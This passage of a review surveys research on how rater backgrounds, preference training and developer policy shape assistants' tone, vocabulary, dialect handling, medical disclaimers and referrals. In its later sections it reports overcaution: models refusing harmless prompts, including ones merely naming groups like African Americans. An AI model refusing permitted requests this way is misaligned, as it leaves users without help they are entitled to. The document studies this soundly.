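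Evidence about deference is much thinner. Pei and Jurgens found that more educated Americans scored the same emails as less polite, and they connect this with social status. Perhaps people used to deference expect more of it, but nobody tested that explanation. Borah and colleagues designed a more suitable human study, asking 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States both what they would choose in each scenario and what their society expects. A single question would confuse the two, because a rater might privately like a casual tone and still choose a deferential reply that she thinks is proper. If the groups were equal, each country had about 40 people, which is enough to detect only fairly large national differences.

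Some preferences seem to be widely shared. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, people rated how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, and the averages were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Opinions varied much more about whether a model should share the user's values, which averaged 54. Refusals lowered a reply's score more than phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did, which suggests that many people dislike being refused. But this result is an average over all raters, so it doesn't show that people in every country dislike refusals equally.

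None of these datasets measures whether people in different countries differ in how blunt they want an assistant's criticism to be. Preferences may well differ, as is often said, but American scores for office emails can't show it. Researchers could test this with the method Zhang and colleagues used for values. They would write a blunt and a gentle version of the same criticism, have professionals translate both, and ask representative samples in each country to choose between them.

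## Do differences between raters reach the finished model?

Raters from different groups judge politeness, offence and safety somewhat differently. Users would notice these differences only if they survived training, and several steps can erase them. For example, a developer may keep only the majority's verdict, or show raters replies too similar to cause much disagreement. The most direct test is to train copies of one model on different groups' feedback and compare how the copies behave.

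### One model, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this test on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. A model without safety filters wrote the replies, so some were offensive. Emotional awareness is the closest of these measures to manners.

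Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than White participants. These figures come from a statistical model, and probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not average scores. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. On toxicity, chance-corrected agreement within a group ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

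The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' replies. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. These effects were consistent across the seven models. The choice of group for the toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness, nor did the choice of group for the emotional awareness ratings make a clear difference to toxicity.

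The differences between these groups reached the finished models, but they were small. How the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more.

| Two ways of training on toxicity ratings | Gap between the finished models' toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings or yes/no ratings | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority verdict | 0.084 |
| Every rating or unanimous verdicts only | 0.203 |

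In each row the first option gave the less toxic model. The last gap partly reflects a shortage of data, because participants disagreed about 85 per cent of the time and a rule that keeps only unanimous verdicts discards most of the ratings. The gap for majority voting is harder to attribute to missing data, because averaging presumably also leaves one score per reply and worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. A developer could therefore change a model more by choosing how to settle disagreements than by replacing every woman in the pool with a man.

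Conservative and Black participants rated emotional awareness more generously, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters may be satisfied with a lukewarm reply to someone in distress, so their ratings do little to train the model to write a warmer one. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scored the models by its own standard. Its scores matched human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time, but those experts have their own norms too. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might suit Black users better and still score lower. Asking each group to judge all the finished models would help distinguish these explanations.

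The differences may also not come from the groups' norms. Each reply had only about three raters, so some replies must have gone to members of one group and not the other, and the copies didn't all learn from the same replies. Using seven models shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but all seven learned from the same people, and another sample of conservatives might have produced a different gap.

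### A majority in the data, a larger majority in the model

Developers usually pool feedback from many people, and some groups supply more of it than others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to measure what happens to the larger group's lead. The researchers compared two groups at a time, by political party, education or religion, and kept only the questions on which their majorities gave different answers. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They set some questions aside for testing and trained on 25 rewordings of each of the others.

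For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They used base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families and trained each one in five ways. One used only demonstrations, and the other four followed demonstrations with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest.

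The agreement score records which group a trained model sides with. If its answer matches the first group's majority on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, then

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score compares this with p, the first group's share of the training data:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

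Suppose Democrats' answers make up 70 per cent of the data. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democrats' answer 88 times, the Republicans' answer 10 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 88/98, or about 0.90. Its amplification score is 0.20, the difference between that score and the Democrats' 0.70 share of the data.

On questions that the training data covered, every model amplified the majority for every pair of groups. Counting only each model's most likely answer could explain part of this, because a model that gives the Democrats' answer a probability of 70 per cent on every question would then choose it every time. But the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, when they diluted the opinions with ordinary training data, and when they started from models that had already been through post-training.

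The training method affected amplification more than the model or the pair of groups did. Training that ended with demonstrations or DPO strongly amplified the majority, while training that ended with GRPO amplified it least. The researchers suggest that GRPO has little signal to learn from once a model gives nearly the same answer in every sample, because the rewards then barely differ. Teaching the models to write out their reasoning before answering also brought their agreement scores close to the proportions in the data.

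For DPO, the formula for a finished assistant suggests why a majority grows. DPO's score for an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, divided by β. If a share p of the pairs prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is log(p/(1−p)). Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\text{final}(A)}{\text{final}(B)} = \frac{\text{start}(A)}{\text{start}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

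If the starting model has no preference and β is 1, a 70 per cent majority among raters stays at 70 per cent in the finished model. If β is 3, the odds become (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and the majority grows to 93 per cent.

The equation also shows why DPO keeps an earlier leaning. When the data are balanced, p/(1−p) is 1, so a model that starts at 95 per cent for A stays there. With β at 3, moving it to even odds would take data in which raters prefer B in about 73 per cent of pairs. Training on demonstrations does not preserve the earlier leaning, because its loss depends only on how well the model predicts the examples. If half the examples give each answer, the loss is lowest at even odds, wherever the model started.

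Real training falls well short of these ideal results, but the experiment broadly matched them. The researchers used demonstrations to give eleven copies of a Llama model party leanings from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of demonstrations could return any copy to neutral with a mixture between 40 and 60 per cent. After balanced DPO, the copies stayed close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. When the training included GRPO, some copies did not return to neutral with any mixture.

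The researchers had taught the models those leanings in the first stage of post-training, and they didn't score the untuned base models. So the experiment shows that DPO preserves what an earlier stage of post-training taught. The equation would apply equally to a leaning from pretraining, but the researchers didn't test that.

Survey answers are also much less noisy than raters' choices between replies. The researchers treated each group's majority answer as the whole group's, so a group that split 55 to 45 counted as unanimous. Suppose 55 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second prefer A, and the first group supplies 70 per cent of the raters. Real raters would choose A 52 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45), but the figure in the experiment's data would be 70 per cent. With β at 3, that 52 per cent would rise only to 56. The disagreement inside each group, which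 studies of raters find to be large, would cancel most of the effect.

The models' opinions also shifted in the direction of the data on questions that the researchers had kept out of training, but by less. This shift levelled off once one group's share passed about 70 per cent.

These differences can also spread to other models. In a further test, partisan Llama models answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families then learned from those answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leaning in every combination tested, although none of the questions asked for an opinion.

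### Choosing from what the model offers

Raters can choose only between the replies they are shown, and Zhang and colleagues found, before building their Community Alignment dataset, that these replies seldom differ much in values. They measured values on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

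Developers normally sample replies independently, usually up to four per prompt. Averaged across the models in the study, only 15 per cent of sets of four contained at least one traditional reply, and 30 per cent contained at least one that emphasised security. A model that gave a traditional reply 4 per cent of the time would produce the first figure, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, because varying the wording doesn't necessarily vary the values expressed.

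The researchers remedied this by asking one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values", so that it could make each reply different from the others. Traditional replies then appeared in 60 per cent of sets, and replies that emphasised security in 53 per cent. If the 4 per cent rate is about right, a rater would have to read more than 20 independently sampled replies to have the same chance of seeing a traditional one.

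To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues paired the prompts from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' survey, with three sets of replies. The first came from a single Llama model sampled in the usual way, the second was PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third came from the same Llama model asked to vary its replies. GPT-4o then played a rater who cared about only one value, such as tradition, and picked the reply that fitted it better. The team trained two Llama assistants, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's choices.

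After training on either of the ordinary sets, the assistants expressed the chosen value better than their starting versions only about as often as chance would predict. After training on the varied set, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's choices favoured one value far more consistently than any real group of people would, yet they hardly changed the models when the replies were too alike. Real raters from two countries, whose preferences overlap, would presumably have changed them even less.

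The same reasoning may explain why Ali and colleagues did find an effect. They used an unfiltered model so that participants would see a wide range of replies, some of them toxic, which left room for groups to disagree. The usual pairs of replies may be less limiting for studying manners, since they differ mostly in tone and length, but they may still not include a blunt reply.

Zhang and colleagues later collected about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In the first exchange of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and Llama's default one. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters disagree about the same prompt. A developer could use the data to train separate assistants on different countries'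 choices.

### The case of "delve"

The best-known claim that raters' backgrounds shaped an assistant concerns vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, certain words became more common in scientists' abstracts. In PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. That year, the journalist Alex Hern argued in a Guardian newsletter that cheap, outsourced labour in Africa was shaping AI English. He wrote that words like "delve" are more common in some varieties of English that raters speak, such as Nigerian English, and that ChatGPT had picked up the habit from them.

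Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused. They looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which collects text and speech from many English-speaking countries, and found that they were not especially common in any variety of English. This is only weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because most of the corpus's national collections have only about a million words. If Nigerians used "delve" five times as often as it appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2020, a collection of that size would contain about three examples, and a count that small could easily be due to chance.

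Juzek and Ward got a clearer result by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They gave both models 10,000 abstracts by scientists, along with ChatGPT's rewritten versions, and measured how unpredictable the text was to each model. The two kinds of abstract were about equally unpredictable to the base model, at 1.616 for the scientists' and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's were noticeably more predictable to the chat model, at 0.886 against 1.051 for the scientists'. Something in post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, though the measure covers everything about the prose and not just the 21 words.

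They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could be chance. They disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because by then many people associated the word with ChatGPT. If so, responses collected after the word became notorious can't show what raters thought of it before.

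Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, redesigned both tests. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them continue. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base version, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. The base model wrote only about two million words, so 0.6 per million means roughly one occurrence, and the percentage increases for the rarest words are unreliable. The overall pattern is much more reliable. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, it also used 813 significantly more than the scientists had.

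For the second test, the researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them from Africa. Participants compared pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of about the same length, one with many of the words that tuning had favoured and one with few. The researchers removed nearly half the responses as careless, which left 4,039 choices. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time. They chose it 54.5 per cent of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced" and 46.6 per cent when it did, so "nuanced" may have started to put readers off as well.

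A 52.4 per cent preference is probably real, but it doesn't easily account for the size of the change in vocabulary. Juzek and Ward suggest that small preferences become entrenched when training scales them up. More ratings would make a developer's estimate of the preference more precise, but wouldn't make the preference stronger. In the formula for a finished assistant, a 52.4 per cent preference raises the odds of the favoured version by about 10 per cent if β is 1. A 29-fold rise in "underscore" would need β to be about 35, even if that word alone were responsible for the whole preference. Real raters may have had stronger preferences than these participants, or training may have penalised drift very lightly. Demonstrations may also have supplied many of the words. Juzek and Ward doubt that, but nobody can check by comparing Meta's two released versions of Llama 3.2, because they differ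 in both demonstrations and preference data.

The 2025 experiment doesn't test Hern's explanation directly. Juzek and Ward excluded every abstract that contained "delve" or any of 20 other overused words, to avoid the backlash against them, and they didn't show the same pairs to people in countries such as Britain or the United States. If British readers also chose the wordier version 52 per cent of the time, the preference would not come from African English. Juzek and Ward suggest other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may be speeding up a change that younger people had begun. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality, wherever they are from.

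The larger obstacle is that nobody outside the companies knows who the raters were. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters gives Hern's account little support, since none of the three largest groups was African, but the sample was tiny and the model was an earlier one. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, which doesn't show that they also judged its prose. The evidence supports the claim that post-training gave assistants much of this vocabulary, and makes it plausible that raters' taste contributed, but it doesn't show that the taste was African.

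### Dialects and countries

Tuning can also affect whose English a model understands. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested assistants built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at different stages of post-training. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints, without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read a transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

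Before post-training, the Mistral model guessed right about 8 per cent of the time for players of each dialect. Training on one set of demonstrations raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. Another set produced larger gains, again largest for Americans and smallest for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Preference training added comparatively little.

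The raters' dialects are unlikely to have caused the gap, since most of it appeared before any preference training, and GPT-4 had judged the preference data for three of the four finished assistants. The demonstrations are a more likely cause. Ryan and colleagues found a related effect across languages. About 13 per cent of one supposedly English set of demonstrations was in other languages, mainly because it included conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The model trained on it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages they tested.

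They also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. The chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to Americans' than to Nigerians'. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not in Germany or Australia. The figures from before tuning may be less reliable, because an untuned model's tendency to pick the first option could match one country's opinions by accident.

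Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model that scored answers for Starling, one of the assistants. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.85 with those in the 2023 poll. Yet the preferences in its training data came from GPT-4, not from American raters. A model can therefore match a nation's opinions without people from that nation having judged its answers, which is another reason for caution about tracing "delve" to Africa.

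The finished assistant, Starling, didn't adopt the reward model's ranking of countries. Its ranking resembled those of the other models built on Mistral, and the Llama models' rankings also resembled each other. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that its training prompts don't raise, and that the assistant then keeps what it learned in pretraining. Their measures could exaggerate the mismatch, because they ranked countries for the assistants by how predictable each model found a sentence naming the country, which probably depends a good deal on how often the country's name appears in text.

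Later experiments complicate both findings. Borah and colleagues' 2026 comparison of tuned models found that developers can push models in opposite directions on the choice between custom and personal preference, so the shift towards American opinion in a few assistants from 2023 may not be typical. The 2026 experiments with mixtures of survey answers found that opinions spread weakly to questions outside the training data. But those questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, while a Reddit thread about flags probably had little in common with the prompts used to train Starling. If manners follow the same pattern, raters who judge only requests for code and recipes may have little effect on how an assistant talks about a poem.

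## Where does professional caution come from?

The three forms of professional caution (declining, adding a disclaimer and sending the user to a professional) may have different origins, because the web has better examples of some than of others.

### Three habits and their precedents

Advice to see a professional is the form of caution with the most precedent in pretraining text. Clinic web pages commonly end by listing signs that you should see a doctor, and forum users give the same advice more briefly.

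Disclaimers are common online too, but in forms that don't suit an assistant well. Health sites put theirs in a footer, which text-extraction tools often remove from web pages. Forum users write "I'm not a lawyer, but" and then give the advice anyway. Before chatbots, hardly anyone had a reason to write "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice".

Declining to answer appears least often in pretraining text, since most people who can't answer a stranger's question don't reply. But some forums forbid requests for medical advice, and LLaMA 1 learned from pretraining to refuse some harmful requests, though bluntly. Nobody seems to have counted how often each habit appears in pretraining text, so this ranking is a guess.

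It's easier to check what developers have asked for. OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models' conduct in its Model Spec. Under the October version, an assistant answering legal, medical or financial questions should inform the user but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. It should also add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both.

In the examples, the assistant breaks the rules if it simply names the condition when a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains the likely cause and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. The assistant also breaks the rules if it responds to a question about buying a stock only by explaining that it isn't a licensed adviser and can't help, or if it opens its reply to a suicidal user with "I am not a therapist."

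OpenAI (2025) had already written in the February version that the assistant should never avoid a topic just because it is sensitive. One of its examples of a violation is refusing to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader. By 2025, then, OpenAI wanted the assistant to give plenty of information and referrals, keep any disclaimers brief, and rarely refuse.

### Counting disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often successive models included a disclaimer. They collected 500 medical questions that people often type into search engines, a hundred each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put each question three times to 17 models released since 2022, using the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) rather than the consumer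 apps. They counted a reply only if it stated that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Suggesting that the user consult a physician didn't count.

The average disclaimer rate was 26.3 per cent for 2022, 12.4 for 2023, 7.5 for 2024 and 0.97 for 2025. Sharma and colleagues fitted a line through these figures and estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year. But the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 figure. It gave disclaimers 57.2 per cent of the time, while the other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3 per cent, so most developers' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024.

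GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers didn't closely match how dangerous the subject was. They appeared in 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health, 13.7 per cent on emergencies and 0.3 per cent on drug safety. The researchers suggest that companies' policies may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive subjects.

A much larger count confirms that disclaimers are now rare in most models, but it shows a less simple trend. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short case descriptions, most of them of psychiatric conditions, each in three versions, told by a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They asked 41 models five follow-up questions about each version, three times each, which produced 35,055 answers. They then used a language model to record whether each answer recommended seeing a professional and whether it included a disclaimer.

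Eighty-five per cent of all answers recommended a professional and 11 per cent carried a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern in disclaimers across families or generations. Claude and Mistral models, old and new, hardly ever gave them. The rate in several other families varied a lot from one model to the next, as these results for the patient's voice show.

| Model, older to newer within each family | Disclaimer | Recommends a professional |
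|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 51% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |

In these families, disclaimers fell sharply while referrals hardly changed. The later OpenAI models fit the company's rule, which accepts either a disclaimer or a referral. Even an old model's disclaimer rate depends on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in four-fifths of its mental health answers in the 2025 study, but in no more than a quarter under any of the three voices here.

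The referral figures are rougher. Human coders agreed with each other only 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer recommended a professional, and they counted fewer referrals than the judging model did (74 per cent against 85). They agreed much more often about disclaimers.

A referral also doesn't make the rest of an answer cautious. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which patients press a model to endorse an unsafe belief, found many answers that mentioned risks or recommended professional care but still gave the patient a way to go ahead.

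### What a fast change can show

Some of the changes in disclaimer rates were far too quick for web text to explain. Developers all draw on the same web, so a rate set by web text should change slowly and in much the same way for each of them. Sharma and colleagues also showed models medical images, and the share of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms that carried a disclaimer fell from 11.7 per cent in the May 2024 version to 1.7 per cent in August and none in November. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI changed the model's post-training, but there are other possible explanations.

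New pretraining data is one possible explanation for the drop in disclaimers. GPT-4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from different text, and some of the models in the table may have too. But newer web text includes more chatbot replies, which should have taught models to give more disclaimers. A developer could filter such phrases out, but that would itself be a policy decision. New pretraining also probably doesn't explain the differences between three versions of GPT-4o released within six months, although OpenAI hasn't published enough to rule it out.

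Developers can also change an assistant's conduct without training, by rewriting the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's message. Both studies queried the models through APIs, and Flathers and colleagues sent no system prompt, so changes to the instructions in consumer apps can't explain the results. Developers could still add instructions on their own servers, which an outsider couldn't detect. Because both studies used APIs, neither measured exactly what people see in the apps.

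Product decisions may also explain why chatbots give fewer medical disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers may be a way to win users' trust and increase use. ChatGPT also shows a general notice asking people to check important facts, which makes a disclaimer in each answer partly redundant. If managers decided to drop the disclaimers, the change still came after pretraining, but it isn't evidence of what raters thought good manners or good medicine required.

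Models may also drop disclaimers as they become more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that models better at reading the images gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models are both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so the correlation would appear even if accuracy had no influence. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell which design changes caused the decline.

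The date of a policy update isn't a reliable guide to when a model's behaviour changed either. After OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. According to Analytics Insight, the update restated existing limits on tailored advice that requires a licence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, said the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

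The evidence that professional caution comes from post-training and policy is therefore good for disclaimers but much weaker for referrals. Nearly all of the 41 models, which came from eight developers, send patients to professionals. We would expect this if the models learned the habit from the same web text, if every developer asked for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or if newer models copied older ones. Flathers and colleagues tested no base models, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

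Their comparison of voices gives a hint about where the caution comes from. Models recommended a professional in 95 per cent of answers to patients and relatives but 66 per cent of answers to clinicians, and all 41 did so less often for clinicians. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge eating, they also gave clinicians a dose more often, in 70 of 240 answers compared with 4 of 265 to everyone else. Medical writing makes the same distinction, since journals print doses and patient leaflets tell people to ask their doctor. It seems unlikely that all eight developers wrote guidelines on this point, so the models probably learned at least some of the distinction from pretraining.

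### Caution beyond its purpose

Developers also instil caution that nobody asked for. The best-documented case is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the helpful-and-harmless dataset used in several experiments described earlier. Its "harmless" part comes from the red-team task, so the preferred reply is the one workers judged less harmful.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of these preferred replies. Only 11.8 per cent fit the dataset's purpose, such as a refusal with a reason. Another 43.7 per cent were harmful, and were preferred because the other reply was worse. The remaining 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense.

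They then trained three older base models on the data, choosing models with no safety training so that any new caution would come from the dataset. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, then applied DPO. The table shows how often each model refused prompts from XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions containing alarming words.

| Base model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
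|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 25.95% | 62.54% |

Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but many of the matches were apologies for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of the fully trained GPT-2's outputs, compared with 0.1 per cent for the version trained only on helpfulness. The model seems to have learned apology, confusion and caution as one habit because they appeared together in the preferred replies.

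The fully trained GPT-2 also refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30 per cent of those that mentioned young people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where workers were provoking the model, so a model could learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger. Removing every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms cut GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts to 23 per cent, although Pythia's rose slightly.

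The excess caution came from the poor replies on offer and from asking workers only which one was worse, not from the workers' own norms. Preferring a confused reply to a racist one is sensible. By the time of the audit, other developers had trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found that they refused between 0.26 and 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. How often a model refused these prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave harmful answers (a correlation of −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused the most harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.7 per cent of dangerous ones.

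Refusal habits were fairly stable within a model family, and Al Hasan and Biswas credit this to post-training. This inference is shaky because successive Llama models also share a developer's approach to pretraining. The paper's results for two models with related origins are better evidence. Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 0.16 per cent of dangerous prompts, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 gave them to 29.71 per cent. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen maths model on answers from its much larger R1, so later training seems to have removed most of the caution or never added it.

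Refusal rates also vary by topic. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused 16.3 per cent of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3 per cent of those about illegal activities. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of the harmless borderline prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot, and on average they refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

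A single refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. A better measure is Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. For the fully trained GPT-2 above, it would be 61 − 34, or 27 points. *RefusalBench* (2026) applied this kind of measure to biology research prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models tested but scored close to zero, so it was hardly better than chance at telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Training can evidently make a model refuse more often without making it better at telling which requests are dangerous.

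### Caution written by professionals

Developers now ask clinicians to define good caution directly. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, scores them against rubrics written by physicians. A physician can reward an answer for asking how long a patient's chest has been tight, or mark it down for a referral so vague that the patient stays at home. A rater who only picks the better of two replies can't record these distinctions.

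In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts took part, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies as demonstrations, and clinicians also assessed over 1,800 of the models' responses, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*.

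The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 27 to 92 per cent on prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent on prompts about suicide. OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the standard, so the figures measure how closely the model followed the company's guide, not how patients fared. This was an update to an existing product, not a new generation of model, and it is the clearest case of professionals changing an assistant's caution after pretraining.

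Training can also spread caution to subjects it never mentions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good reply. The researchers compared a model trained on an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with one that received the same amount of training but had 5 per cent of the mixture replaced by these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.

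In a stricter version, the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations, and the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left out health and science, and the model still improved on ten health and mental health evaluations, some using physicians' rubrics. So part of what doctors reward seems to be general good conduct, such as admitting uncertainty.

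Jagadeesh and colleagues connect their work to the persona selection view, and their evidence fits it, though OpenAI ran many of the tests internally. They don't report how often the models sent people to doctors or refused harmless requests, so it's unclear whether the training made the models more cautious overall or better at judging when to be cautious.

### Whose professional norms?

OpenAI draws its clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, according to a company statement that Stephen quotes in Irish Tech News. That network is far more varied than the group of 28 regular Anthropic workers who answered a survey in 2022. But it averages only about five people per country, and a doctor who once worked in Kenya may have trained and spent most of her career in Britain. The number of countries doesn't show how many clinicians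 come from each or how OpenAI settles their disagreements.

The specialists OpenAI consults vary by project. Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners worked on the 2025 update. For later work on recognising harmful intent across several conversations, OpenAI consulted specialists in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm. These are sensible choices for conversations about distress, but a cardiologist might set a different threshold for when a tight chest needs medical attention. The Model Spec also applies the same general rule to law and finance, where lawyers and advisers have their own customs.

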